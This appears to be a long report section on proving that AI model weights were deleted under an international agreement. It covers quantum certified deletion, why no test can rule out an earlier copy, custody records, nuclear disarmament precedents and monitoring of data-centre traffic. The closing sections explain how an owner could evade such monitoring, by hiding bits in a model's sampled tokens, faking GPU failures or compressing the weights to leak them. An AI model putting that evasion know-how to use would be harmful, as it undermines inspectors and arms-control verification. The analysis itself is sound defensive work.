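Hiroka and colleagues use public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The sender encrypts the message with Broadbent and Islam's scheme under a fresh key, then encrypts that key with a public-key scheme. Their security proof requires a public-key scheme for which one can make a fake ciphertext and later supply a private key that appears to decrypt it to any chosen content. Cryptographers can build one from any standard secure public-key scheme. The combined scheme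 is secure only if the recipient cannot break the public-key encryption, while Broadbent and Islam assume only the laws of physics and equipment that works as described.

Hiroka and colleagues also gave versions for a sender with no quantum equipment. The two sides exchange ordinary messages, and at the end the recipient's quantum computer holds the encrypted message. The exchange has to go back and forth, because a recipient that could prepare the quantum message from a single transmission could prepare it twice, delete one copy and decrypt the other. One version models a hash function as perfectly random and assumes that learning with errors is hard. Learning with errors is the problem of solving a large system of linear equations whose answers have been slightly altered. Another version relies on more exotic cryptographic tools. None of these versions is secure against a recipient with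 unlimited computing power, which could calculate everything that its own quantum computer does.

*Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (Dey and Safavi-Naini, 2026) avoids public keys. The sender and recipient start with related random strings, which an eavesdropper may partly know, and derive fresh keys from them. One of the paper's two constructions uses such a key in Broadbent and Islam's scheme and is secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The other uses a short key and the standard AES cipher, but encrypts the message one bit at a time. Both need someone to distribute the random strings beforehand, which may be awkward between rival states.

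### Secrecy that lasts after deletion

Hiroka and colleagues promise secrecy only against recipients with limited computing power, even after deletion. This is a weakness for model weights, because a government could store whatever data it still has and wait for better computers.

Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, removed it with a method much like the eight-qubit example. The sender masks one message bit with the XOR of the mask bits, then encrypts the masked bit and the list of bases under any standard scheme that resists quantum computers. If the recipient can't break the encryption before handing over a valid certificate, no amount of computing power will recover the message bit afterwards.

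The method needs many qubits for each message bit. The number grows with the security level, and a typical choice would be about 128. The method cannot simply encrypt a long message at once because one step of the proof replaces the masked bit with a guess, which is right half the time. Each additional bit would halve the chance of guessing the whole message correctly, so after a few dozen bits the proof would guarantee almost nothing.

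*Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) gets around this by analyzing the message one piece at a time. For long messages, its scheme needs only slightly more than one qubit per bit, and it keeps the lasting secrecy. Broadbent and Islam's scheme already used about as few qubits, but it has neither reusable keys nor the stronger kind of secrecy for public-key encryption.

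### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors*, Poremba (2023) built the first homomorphic encryption scheme with certified deletion and suggested using it for machine learning on private data.

Bartusek and Khurana's method also works with homomorphic encryption. The server must carry out the calculation without measuring any qubits, run it backwards to restore the original encrypted data, and then delete that data. A server that measured the encrypted result to keep an ordinary copy would disturb the qubits and could no longer run the calculation backwards, so it would fail the deletion check. The guarantee assumes that the server behaves honestly during the calculation and tries to cheat only afterwards. Chung and colleagues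 cite later work by Bartusek and others on servers that may cheat throughout.

### Certificates that anyone can check

In most of the schemes described so far, only the sender can check a certificate, using a secret record of the check bits. A recipient who obtained this record could forge the certificate. This would be a drawback in an international agreement, because a third state would have to take the sender's word that the certificate was valid.

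Anyone can verify a certificate from Poremba's scheme by checking that it solves a published equation and is the right size. The scheme's security originally rested on an unproved conjecture about a hash function. Bartusek, Khurana and Poremba (2023), in *Publicly-Verifiable Deletion via Target-Collapsing Functions*, proved the conjecture from standard assumptions, including that learning with errors is hard.

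A simpler design uses a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A toy example is squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 7, which gives 2 for both 3 and 4. The sender publishes the 2 and sends a quantum state that combines 3 and 4, with the message bit stored in the relationship between them. To delete the bit, the recipient measures the state and gets either 3 or 4 at random, which destroys the relationship. Anyone can then apply the function to the recipient's number and check that it gives 2. With a real function, nobody could find a number that passes this check from the published value alone.

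Chung and colleagues added public checking to their economical scheme, at the cost of assuming that another problem about linear equations is hard.

### Programs that the holder can delete

An AI model is useful only if its holder can run it, so a deletable program would suit weights better than a deletable message. The main idea in this area is secure software leasing, in which the holder of a program in quantum form can run it until they return it, but not afterward. *Publicly Verifiable Deletion from Minimal Assumptions* (2023) cites the primary paper, Ananth and La Placa's *Secure Software Leasing* (2021).

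Cryptographers have applied certified deletion to some very simple programs. *Certified Everlasting Secure Collusion-Resistant Functional Encryption, and More* (2023) defines it for compute-and-compare programs, which apply a function to an input and release a stored message only if the result equals a set value, much like a password check. The holder runs a deletion procedure on the scrambled program and gets an ordinary, non-quantum certificate. A language model is quite different because it produces useful answers to almost any input.

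Chung and colleagues' results also cover secure software leasing, and the version for these more complex tasks needs about four qubits per bit. The results make existing schemes more efficient but do not widen the range of programs those schemes can handle.

### The qubits needed for a trillion parameters

Broadbent and Islam designed their scheme to need only simple equipment that can prepare and measure single qubits. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first laboratory test of the scheme, at the University of Ottawa. The experiment used the twist of a photon's wave instead of its polarisation. The twist can take more than two values, so one photon can hold more than one bit. The table shows the results for photons with two, four and eight possible values. The error limit is the highest error rate at which the message can still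 be kept secret.

| Values per photon | Error rate | Error limit | Message bits per photon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

All three error rates are well within the limits. Hufnagel and colleagues calculated the message bits per photon from the error rates. Their source delivered about 22,000 photons per second, but only about 1,000 got through the apparatus, mainly because the devices that shape and read the photons lose most of them.

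An 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 has 8.4 trillion bits. The next table gives estimates of how many qubits a sender would need to encrypt it, and how long the qubits would take to arrive if each photon carried one and 1,000 arrived per second. The estimate for Broadbent and Islam's scheme uses their security formula, allows for 2% errors and keeps the risk of failure below one in a trillion. The other estimates ignore errors.

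| What the qubits protect | Qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, Broadbent and Islam's scheme | 10.4 trillion | 330 years |
| All the weights, Bartusek and Khurana's scheme, 128 qubits per bit | 1,075 trillion | 34,000 years |
| All the weights, Chung and colleagues' scheme | at least 8.4 trillion | at least 270 years |
| Only a 256-bit key, Broadbent and Islam's scheme | 2,650 | 2.7 seconds |

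To deliver 10.4 trillion qubits in a day, the equipment would have to handle 120 million per second, about 120,000 times the rate in the Ottawa experiment. Better sources and detectors, or many of them in parallel, could close some of this gap.

The last row avoids the problem by combining certified deletion with cryptographic erase. The sender encrypts the weights in the ordinary way and uses qubits only for the 32-byte key. The encrypted weights stay on the recipient's drives after the key is gone, so the recipient could read them if anyone ever broke the ordinary encryption. This loses a large part of the appeal of certified deletion, which is that its protection doesn't depend on future advances in computing.

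The other hardware problem is storage, because a recipient who wants to postpone the choice between reading and deleting has to keep the qubits intact until then. Hufnagel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet fully realised a quantum memory that could store and release arbitrary states. Storing trillions of qubits for the months or years of an agreement would be far harder.

Without a quantum memory, the recipient has to choose how to measure each photon as it arrives. It can measure them all in the message basis, record the results and wait for the decryption key, or measure them all in the deletion basis and send the certificate. Hufnagel and colleagues suggest a use that fits this limit, in which the sender repeatedly transmits a key or a software licence and the recipient deletes each copy, with proof, until it wants to use one.

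### Weights that the owner already has

These schemes protect a sender against a recipient who has never seen the message in readable form. In Dey and Safavi-Naini's cloud storage example, the cloud company has the encrypted file and someone else has the key. Dey and Safavi-Naini attribute the power of certified deletion to this separation.

Certified deletion can't prove erasure when a country gives up a model that it trained itself, because the developer has already stored and copied the weights as ordinary numbers. If inspectors asked the developer to encrypt the weights into qubits and then delete the encrypted copy, the certificate would be valid, but the original file would still be on the drive. The inspectors couldn't encrypt the weights themselves, because they would first need access to them, which the developer has good reason to refuse.

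Certified deletion has a great advantage over filling the memory, but only for data that the prover originally received in quantum form. As Poremba points out, it doesn't require a limit on the prover's memory, because extra drives don't help a recipient who can't copy the qubits.

In principle, a developer could train a model entirely under homomorphic encryption, with the inspectors holding the key, so that no readable weights ever existed on its servers. The developer would need a quantum computer that could carry out the whole training run without any measurements. It could also use the finished model only if the inspectors decrypted the outputs.

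### A model lent in encrypted form

Certified deletion fits better when the prover received the model from someone else. For example, a country might deposit a locked model with a rival as a guarantee, to be unlocked only if the depositor breaks an agreement. When the agreement ends, the depositor wants proof that the rival can no longer unlock the model. Broadbent and Islam describe a similar arrangement for money. A borrower gives the lender an encrypted cheque and will send the key on a set date. If the lender wants its money back early, it deletes the cheque and sends the borrower the deletion certificate.

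The depositor could use the method in the last row of the table, sending the weights under ordinary encryption and the 256-bit key in a few thousand qubits. The rival must be able to store the qubits until it either deletes them or receives the information for reading them. If it can't, the depositor could send the key again every day and ask for a certificate each time, as Hufnagel and colleagues suggest. If a day passed without a valid certificate, the rival might have read the key. But it still couldn't use what it had read without the list of bases and the rest of the secret information.

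The depositor could get much of this protection without quantum equipment by never sending the key. Certified deletion helps only if the key might be revealed later, perhaps through theft, a court order or a third party who holds it for both sides. This is a real risk for weights that may stay dangerous for years. But the depositor still has the ordinary encryption key and the weights themselves, and a thief who took either from its servers could bypass the quantum protection.

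Storing a model is much easier than running one. To use a borrowed model, the rival has to calculate with weights it can't read. With homomorphic encryption, the answers would also be encrypted, and the lender would have to decrypt every one. The lender might as well run the model on its own servers and let the rival send questions, which is how most customers already use commercial models. If the lender gave the rival the decryption key instead, the rival could decrypt the weights too.

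Secure software leasing would let the rival run the model without outside help and still prove afterwards that it had deleted it. No known scheme covers a program as complicated as a language model. At four qubits per bit, the leased copy would take up about 34 trillion qubits. The rival would need a quantum computer that could hold the copy and calculate every answer without damaging the stored weights, which is far beyond any existing machine.

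The rival would also have to trust the equipment. If the lender supplied the device that reads the qubits, the rival might fear that the lender was using it to spy on the questions. If the rival built its own, the lender would need a proof that holds for any device. Hiroka and colleagues report that Kundu and Tan constructed one-time encryption with certified deletion that is secure even if the quantum devices are untrustworthy, but that scheme protects a message, not a running program.

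Even under a perfect lease, the rival would keep every answer it got from the model as ordinary text, and could train its own model on those answers.

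## Why a valid proof leaves an earlier copy possible

Even if every method described so far works perfectly, the owner may still have a copy of the weights. Inspectors could fill the servers with random data, watch the old drives burn in a furnace and check every signature, while a copy that an engineer made a year ago sits on a drive in a safe elsewhere. Better engineering would not solve this problem. For ordinary, non-quantum data, a short argument shows that no test of the owner's machines can reveal such a copy.

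### Two worlds with the same inspection

In two different scenarios, the owner has the same data centre, with the same data on the same machines, when the inspectors arrive. In the first, those machines hold the only copy of the weights. In the second, the owner also copied the weights last year to a drive that is now outside the boundary. In both, the owner follows the inspectors' instructions exactly.

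Write s for the contents of every device inside the boundary when the protocol starts, r for the verifier's random choices, and u for chance events in the hardware, such as small delays. The verifier's complete record of the inspection, with all the messages and their timing, depends only on these:

T = f(s, r, u).

The outside drive does not appear in the formula, because an owner who follows the instructions never connects it. Copying a file leaves the original as it was, so s is the same in both worlds, and r and u have the same probabilities. The record T therefore has the same probabilities too. Whatever rule the verifier uses to judge it,

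Pr(accept | earlier copy) = Pr(accept | no earlier copy).

A usable protocol has to accept an honest owner almost every time. It then accepts an owner with an earlier copy just as often.

Suppose a device has four bits of memory, which hold the secret 0110. The verifier sends the random string 1011, and the device writes it over the secret and sends it back. If the device had kept even one bit of the secret, it would have failed at least half the time. But if the owner had copied the secret onto paper last week, the device would still pass and the paper copy would remain.

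A stricter test, such as one with twice as many questions or half the time limit, doesn't help because it makes the protocol harder by exactly the same amount for an honest owner and for one with a copy. The argument also doesn't depend on how much computing power anyone has, so no advance in ordinary cryptography will overturn it.

A valid proof leaves an earlier copy possible because copying leaves no trace. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) note in *Proving Erasure* that a company storing other people's data therefore can't prove that it didn't secretly keep a backup. The European Union and California have laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Bartusek and Khurana write that, for this reason, cryptography can't enforce those laws against a company determined to cheat, although other researchers have worked out what an honest company should do.

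In practice, copying may leave a trace outside the weights, such as a log entry or a gap in the drive inventory. Then s differs between the two worlds, and inspectors who read the logs might notice. But the erasure protocol plays no part in investigating the past, and wiping the machines might even destroy the logs.

### What an accepted proof does to a suspicion

A successful test should not change the inspectors' estimate of the chance that an earlier copy exists. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a copy after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if there is a copy divided by its probability if there is none. By the equation above, this ratio is 1. If the inspectors thought there was a 20% chance of an earlier copy before the test, their estimate should still be 20% afterwards, even if they run the protocol a hundred times.

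The same rule gives a very different result for a copy inside the boundary. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 50% chance that the owner has hidden the weights on the servers, and the test would catch a hidden copy 99.9% of the time. After a pass, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,000.

When the inspectors have both worries, a pass can make an earlier copy seem slightly more likely. In the next table, they start with three possibilities.

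| Owner | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no copy | 70% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Hides the weights inside the boundary | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Has an earlier copy outside | 20% | 100% | 22.2% |

A pass lowers the chance that the owner has a copy anywhere from 30% to about 22%, so the test was worth doing. It almost rules out a copy hidden inside the boundary, and that possibility's 10% is divided proportionally between the other two. Nearly all the remaining suspicion is therefore about the earlier copy. But an owner who knows that inspectors are coming is unlikely to hide the weights on the machines they will test. If the inspectors allow for this from the start, the middle row is close to zero and a pass changes very little.

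### What confines each method

Proofs of secure erasure depend on the fixed memory of one device. Poremba says they achieve a limited notion of deletion under bounded memory assumptions, and that certifying deletion is impossible in general. The formal definition that Bursuc and colleagues use limits only the device's own memory. A distant helper can't act between a question and its reply, but its storage is unlimited. The helper may hold the weights throughout the protocol without contradicting the theorem, which only concerns whether the device is full.

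The possibility of an earlier copy didn't matter for the original purpose, because a sensor that has lost its malware is safe to use even if copies of the malware exist elsewhere. With AI weights, rivals mainly care whether the owner can still run the model, and care very little whether a particular server is clean.

Sanitising or burning a drive affects only that drive. Attestation produces a signed record of one machine's state, usually at one moment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that the main difficulty in checking a state's digital systems is showing that no other systems matter. A state can give inspectors full access to one system while secretly maintaining a parallel one. Destroying a key inside a chip has the same limit, because the chip can't show whether the owner copied the weights before encrypting them.

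Quantum methods differ because reading a quantum message can leave a trace. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf developed a scheme, independently of Broadbent and Islam, that shows how strong the trace can be. It places check qubits at random among the message qubits, as in the eight-qubit example.

Suppose there are a million message qubits and 1,000 checks, and the recipient reads a tenth of all the qubits in the message basis before "deleting" them. It will hit about 100 of the checks, and each of those then has an even chance of coming out wrong. The chance that every check comes out right is about 5 in 10^23. In this case the record differs depending on whether the recipient made a copy, because copying damaged the original. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf compare the scheme to an alarm bell rather than a lock, since the recipient can read nearly all the message if it doesn't mind the verifier finding out.

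The check is unlikely to catch small thefts. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf point out that a recipient who reads a single qubit passes 99.95% of the time. Broadbent and Islam use hashing so that a few stolen bits reveal nothing about the message.

Quantum proofs of deletion require that the secret reached the recipient only in quantum form. A developer has had its own weights as ordinary numbers since training began, so it can copy them without leaving a trace. A developer that kept a copy is then indistinguishable from one that did not.

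### Proving that one has data and that one has not

Proving that you still have a file is much easier than proving that you have erased it. When a company archives the file, an auditor records a short fingerprint that depends on every block of it. Later the auditor picks some blocks at random, and the company returns them with the hashes that link them to the fingerprint. A company that has lost a large part of the file will soon fail this test. Some versions of the test reveal nothing about the file's contents.

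In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An auditor could use a test of this kind to check every year that Anthropic still had them, provided that someone had confirmed at the start that the fingerprint belonged to the real model. No similar test exists for a promise to delete weights.

A valid proof can't rule out an earlier copy because people who have data can always act as though they don't, by not using it. A test can distinguish them from people who lack the data only by asking for something that requires it, such as a part of the data, and anyone hiding a copy will fail that test on purpose.

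Harack and colleagues find the same asymmetry throughout the verification of agreements. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it. For example, the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. To show that it lacks a capability, a state may have to provide a large amount of varied evidence. Similarly, some forms of cryptography can prove that a machine carried out a certain computation, but not that it did nothing else.

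Inspectors are in a better position when some necessary resource has a known and limited supply. Harack and colleagues give the example of computing power, since the more of it a state can account for, the less is left for hidden work. Filling a memory with random data uses the same idea. The owner can't show directly that it lacks the weights, but it can pass a test showing that it holds the random data in a memory too small for both. This works only if the verifier knows the total capacity. Harack and colleagues similarly caution that an account of all the known AI chips is misleading if a state also makes chips in secret.

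### Filling every device in a country

If the boundary included every storage device in the country, an earlier copy could not be kept anywhere in the country. As a rough illustration, a country might have 100 million storage devices of 1 TB each. Over an ordinary 100 Mb/s connection, each device would need about 22 hours to receive its random data. A 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 would fill one part in 190 million of the total storage. By the sampling formula, the inspectors would need about 1.3 billion random reads for a 99.9% chance of finding that much random data missing. This is only 13 reads per device, so the number of reads is not the obstacle.

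The obstacle is making a complete list of devices. It would have to include old laptops, backup tapes, the stock of every computer shop and the drives at secret military sites. If the inspectors overlooked one device in a million, 100 devices would remain unfilled, and any one of them could hold the 4-bit copy. Someone who wanted to keep the weights would only have to leave one drive off the list.

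The inspectors would also have to cut every connection across the border, since a device abroad could otherwise store the filler and supply the answers. Like a single owner, the country would first need to copy the data it wanted to keep, such as hospital records and bank accounts, to storage outside the boundary, and it could copy the weights along with it.

Wiping every device in the country would not rule out a copy on a drive in an embassy or on a rented server abroad. Ruling out every copy this way would require filling every device in the world on the same day.

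### Watching the exits before the weights exist

Inspectors could instead start watching earlier. The two-worlds argument allows the owner to make its copy before the verifier sees anything. If the verifier controls everything that leaves the data centre from before training begins, any copy has to pass through a watched exit. The verifier's record then covers the period when the copying would have happened, so it could differ between the two worlds.

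Even imperfect monitoring helps show whether an earlier copy was taken. Suppose the monitoring would detect nine out of ten attempts to take the weights out, never raises a false alarm, and has detected nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so a 20% suspicion that a copy was taken falls to 2.4%. If the monitoring would detect only half the attempts, the suspicion falls to 11%. A perfect proof of erasure alone would have left it at 20%. The weak point is the estimated detection rate, since nobody has measured it against a state that is trying to get its own weights out.

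Harack and colleagues call the necessary arrangement a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed. The two sides have to check that the hardware inside has no other means of communication, control who enters, and keep out extra equipment. In one version, hardware at the exit uses keys from both sides to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither side alone can read a file that gets out. If the model is later given up, the verifier can make all such files unreadable by destroying its own keys.

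They think even inspectors who can read all the traffic may not understand it, because a sophisticated prover might hide information in details that look like noise. Barnett adds that a developer could try to extract the weights from its own secure hardware, and would find this much easier than an outsider would, so even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would leave some doubt. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would log training by occasionally saving their share of the weights, or a short fingerprint of it, but estimate that this needs one to five years of development.

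The best prospects for proving deletion are at sites that both sides build for the purpose. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre on neutral territory, where software would check a state's encrypted records for violations and the centre would then delete the records. The perimeter would be in place before the first file arrived, and the files would stay only as long as the check took, so the centre could support its claim of deletion in a way that a developer's own training site can't.

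Barnett recommends continued surveillance of any developer that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, to make sure that the weights don't get out, but warns that this may have happened before the surveillance began. For Mistral Large 4 and every other model trained before an agreement takes effect, surveillance would begin too late to rule out an earlier copy.

Inspectors must also start watching early enough in a new model's training. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable as the finished weights, and the developer could have copied one before inspectors arrived for the last week. If the developer makes the new model by training an old one a little further, it may already have a copy of the old one elsewhere and could repeat the extra training to recreate the new one. Inspectors can avoid the two-worlds argument completely only if they watch the model being trained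 from scratch.

### Copies that match no fingerprint

A hidden earlier copy doesn't have to be exact, which makes it harder to recognise as well as harder to find. An agreement might register a fingerprint of the weights, and the owner might let approved software search its remaining storage for a matching file. Rounding the weights, encrypting them or training them for a few more minutes would change the fingerprint, so the search would miss the copy.

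Altered copies can also be much smaller. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report compressing the weights of small models to a sixteenth of their size, with little loss of ability after restoring the weights and training them further. If the result holds for a model as large as Mistral Large 4, the 16-bit version would shrink from 2.1 TB to about 130 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

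An owner can even keep much of a model's ability without keeping any of its weights. In distillation, developers train a new model on the answers of an existing one. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled from answers alone usually perform significantly worse than the original. An owner has more than the answers to work with and would probably lose less ability. The new model can be any size, and comparing their files would not link it to the old one.

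Brown and colleagues recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies where a copy came from. They found that it takes few resources and is reasonably robust. It could help trace a stolen copy after someone finds it. In an inspection, though, the suspect is the owner, who would have to insert the mark and could set aside an unmarked copy first.

An owner who has erased every version of the weights may still have the training data and code, and could use them to train the model again. This takes a large number of GPUs at first, but the number falls as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a model that took 10,000 GPUs to train, assuming the new run lasts as long as the original.

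| Years after the erasure | GPUs needed, falling 3 times a year | GPUs needed, falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 167 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | less than 1 |

The fast rate is hard to believe over three years, and the gap between the columns shows how uncertain the estimates are. Even at the slow rate, the owner could rebuild an equivalent model after three years with a cluster less than a twentieth the size of the original.

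For the erasure to last, an agreement would therefore also have to restrict new training or require the owner to give up the data and code. The data and code are ordinary files too, so the owner can't prove that it has no earlier copy of them either.

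## Searching for copies made before the erasure

Anyone who copied the weights before the erasure had to read them from a drive, get them out of the building and store them somewhere. A proof of erasure doesn't cover these steps, but each can leave evidence on other machines or in people's memories.

The British government learned of such copies in 2013 because their owner, The Guardian newspaper, mentioned them. The Guardian was publishing secret files from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, and the government threatened it with legal action. The Intercept (2015) writes that GCHQ, the agency's British equivalent, forced the journalists to wipe the memory of the computers that held the files. On 20 July a senior editor and a computer expert destroyed the equipment with angle grinders in the newspaper's basement, according to The Irish Times' *Guardian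 reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files*. Nonprofit Quarterly adds that GCHQ technicians watched, took notes and photographs, and left empty-handed.

Nobody could have read those drives again, but copies remained intact in Brazil and the United States, according to DW's *Muzzling the press*. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, had told the officials about the copies beforehand, and he called the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism". Nobody could have learned about the other copies from the technicians' notes. An owner who wants to keep a forbidden model won't mention its copies, so inspectors have to search for them.

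### A custody record from training onward

A custody record is a continuous account of where the weights have been since training produced them. For each checkpoint, it would list when the servers saved the file, the file's fingerprint, the drive that holds it, who has had access to it, and every later copy and deletion. When the owner gives up the model, the inspectors could ask for every listed copy to be destroyed.

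The owner must not be able to rewrite the record later. One way to prevent this is to chain the entries, so that each new fingerprint depends on all the earlier ones. The toy hash function from the memory-filling example adds its inputs, squares the sum and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the chain starts from 7 and the day's entries have the codes 12 (checkpoint saved), 30 (copied to backup) and 45 (checkpoint deleted). The running fingerprints are then 61, 81 and 76, and the inspectors receive the final 76 that evening. If the owner later removes the backup entry, 61 is combined directly with 45 and the chain ends in 36, which doesn't match. The inspectors can detect the change this way, though the number 76 tells them nothing about the model.

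Chaining protects only the entries that someone made. If an engineer copies a checkpoint in secret and makes no entry, the chain stays consistent. The inspectors therefore need measurements that don't depend on anyone's honesty. For example, many solid-state drives count how much data has been read from them, and copying an 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 adds 1.05 TB to the count. Loading the model into a server's memory adds the same amount, so the inspectors would have to compare the count with a log of every restart. The owner could also alter the firmware that does the counting.

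A custody record is easier to keep if there are few places to watch. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring that site closely. Baker and colleagues discuss custody records for AI chips, which inspectors could check with visits, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. The same cameras could show who carried drives in and out. For anyone who trusts the chip maker, attested key release would add a list of every machine that has been able to decrypt the weights.

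### Reconstructing the past from old records

For a model that already exists, nobody kept such a record, so inspectors have to reconstruct one. Besides checking drive records against invoices, they can compare backup schedules with the tapes in storage, and file transfer logs with the owner's list of copies. Baker and colleagues consider financial audits, which check whether an organisation's spending adds up, only a supplement because the owner can forge documents. Forgery is riskier, though, when employees can report it.

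South Africa is the closest precedent. The country secretly built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and announced this in March 1993, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to establish what had happened. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) describes how the agency's team, with help from nuclear weapons experts, interviewed the programme's leading staff and compared the log books that recorded how each weapon was built with handwritten lists of the parts removed from it. The identification numbers on the remaining components matched the records.

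The team could check the uranium much more thoroughly than it could check the paper. It reconstructed how much uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, had entered the pilot enrichment plant and how much had come out in each product. The first calculation showed an apparent discrepancy, which shrank substantially after further visits and a detailed review of old operating records. The team concluded that it was reasonable to regard the balance as consistent.

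No such balance exists for drawings. According to the IAEA, South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement, and the team could not count what had once existed. It had no dismantling records at all for the demonstration device or the early experimental ones. The agency concluded only that it had no information "suggesting the existence of any undeclared facilities", which is weaker than concluding that there were none. Inspectors of a deleted model would have the same problem the team had with the drawings, because weights are also information.

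Robert Kelley took part in the South African, Iraqi and Libyan inspections, and his first lesson from them is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly (*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, 2023). An AI inspection would need to follow the same order. Wiping the servers would destroy the transfer logs, so inspectors should first copy the logs to storage that both sides have sealed. The South African team asked for the remaining archive to be kept for three months, in case questions arose, and then destroyed.

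That team also had to define "destruction". One criterion was that nobody could restore the item faster or more cheaply than by designing or building it again. For weights, this sets a useful lower limit on the effort recovery must take. If the owner still has the data and code, that effort should be compared with the cost of training the model again, which falls every year.

### The copy that Switzerland forgot

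Honest owners lose track of copies too. In 2004 Swiss prosecutors began investigating the Tinners, a family of engineers who supplied parts to Libya's nuclear weapons programme through a smuggling ring run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The papers they seized included detailed plans for an atomic bomb, according to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*. On 14 November 2007 the government ordered everything seized in the police investigation, including copies, destroyed by the end of the year.

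The Swiss government put the director of the Federal Office of Justice in charge of a group that included the attorney general and the head of the federal police. The group collected all the papers it could find but missed a complete set of 39 binders, according to the *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) of the Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales, the Swiss parliament's oversight committees.

In 2006 the police had copied their final report and its attachments for their own use and offered the prosecutors a set. Administrative staff accepted it without the knowledge of the prosecutor in charge. They had no room for the binders, so they put them in a locked, alarmed archive in the same building, where they were forgotten because nobody needed them. The prosecutor came across them on 16 December 2008, months after the destruction. Copies that two federal courts had received during the proceedings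 also survived.

The binders were in a secure government archive and no one was hiding them, but a search limited to the places people remembered would have missed them. The Commissions de gestion believed that a careful look at office procedures would have revealed them, and that the head of the operation should have asked systematically how staff had produced, passed on, copied and stored the papers. Inspectors at an AI company could ask the same questions of each team that handles checkpoints.

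The government treated the rediscovered papers, which included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, more cautiously. An IAEA expert sorted them, and the authorities kept them until the criminal case was over. The papers were then destroyed under IAEA supervision, except for a few documents on uranium enrichment that the agency took, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

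Even then, Switzerland could destroy only the copies within its borders. A leaked IAEA report described by the Los Angeles Times (2008) found that Khan's network had been converting most of its sensitive documents to electronic form so that people could e-mail them or carry them on memory sticks. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* reports that the network had other, unidentified customers.

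### Fingerprints of everything that leaves

The Swiss officials had no list of what had left the police's files. A data centre could have such a list if it recorded its traffic from the start. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording the traffic with a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, without showing the traffic to inspectors.

1. The owner's gateway decrypts arriving traffic and passes it to the device, which handles outgoing traffic the same way in reverse.
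2. The device overwrites the parts of each message's header that a sender can choose freely. A sender who picks port number 5000 or 5001, for example, can transmit one secret bit with each connection. The replacement values are random, and the owner and the inspectors generate them together so that neither controls them.
3. The device holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because a sender could otherwise hide information in the pauses.
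4. A processor hashes the contents and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The owner keeps the contents.
5. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes. The owner must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that it gives the same hash and repeats the calculation that supposedly produced it.

If the owner sends out the weights disguised as a customer's answers, it can still deliver the data behind the hash. But that data won't match the answer the facility gets when it runs the declared model on the declared question.

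Inspectors could work out a very short message from its hash by guessing the message, hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try every possible sequence of up to three tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) within a month. They recommend putting about ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

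By one estimate, a site with 100,000 GPUs answering questions all year at full speed would send out 1,260 petabytes of data if each message carried one token and about 200 bytes of packaging. Storing all of it would take about 45,000 hard drives of 28 TB and cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Less packaging per token would sharply reduce the amount of data.

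Checking the fingerprints is harder than storing them. In the paper's example, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports 0.1% of the records. An 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 would be less than a millionth of that year's traffic, so by the same formula the inspectors would need nearly four million checks for the same chance of finding part of it. They could shorten the search if they knew when the owner had a motive to copy the weights, such as in the weeks before a treaty took effect.

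An owner can also hide data inside genuine answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the owner can steer those choices to spell out a message. Repeating the calculation catches most of this but not all, because its results can vary slightly between runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can still be hidden. For 200,000 GPUs that is 40 million bits per second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. The 130 GB compressed copy from the previous section would take about seven hours.

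This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the owner controls every answer. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that does this and reportedly slows a model very little.

If an encrypted backup of the weights has already left the site legitimately, the owner needs to leak only the key to have a usable copy outside, so even small leaks matter. GPUs sometimes fail, and the owner can leak information by faking a failure at a chosen point in an answer. By the paper's estimate, faking failures at the normal rate would leak about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too few for weights, but a 256-bit key would take only about six hours.

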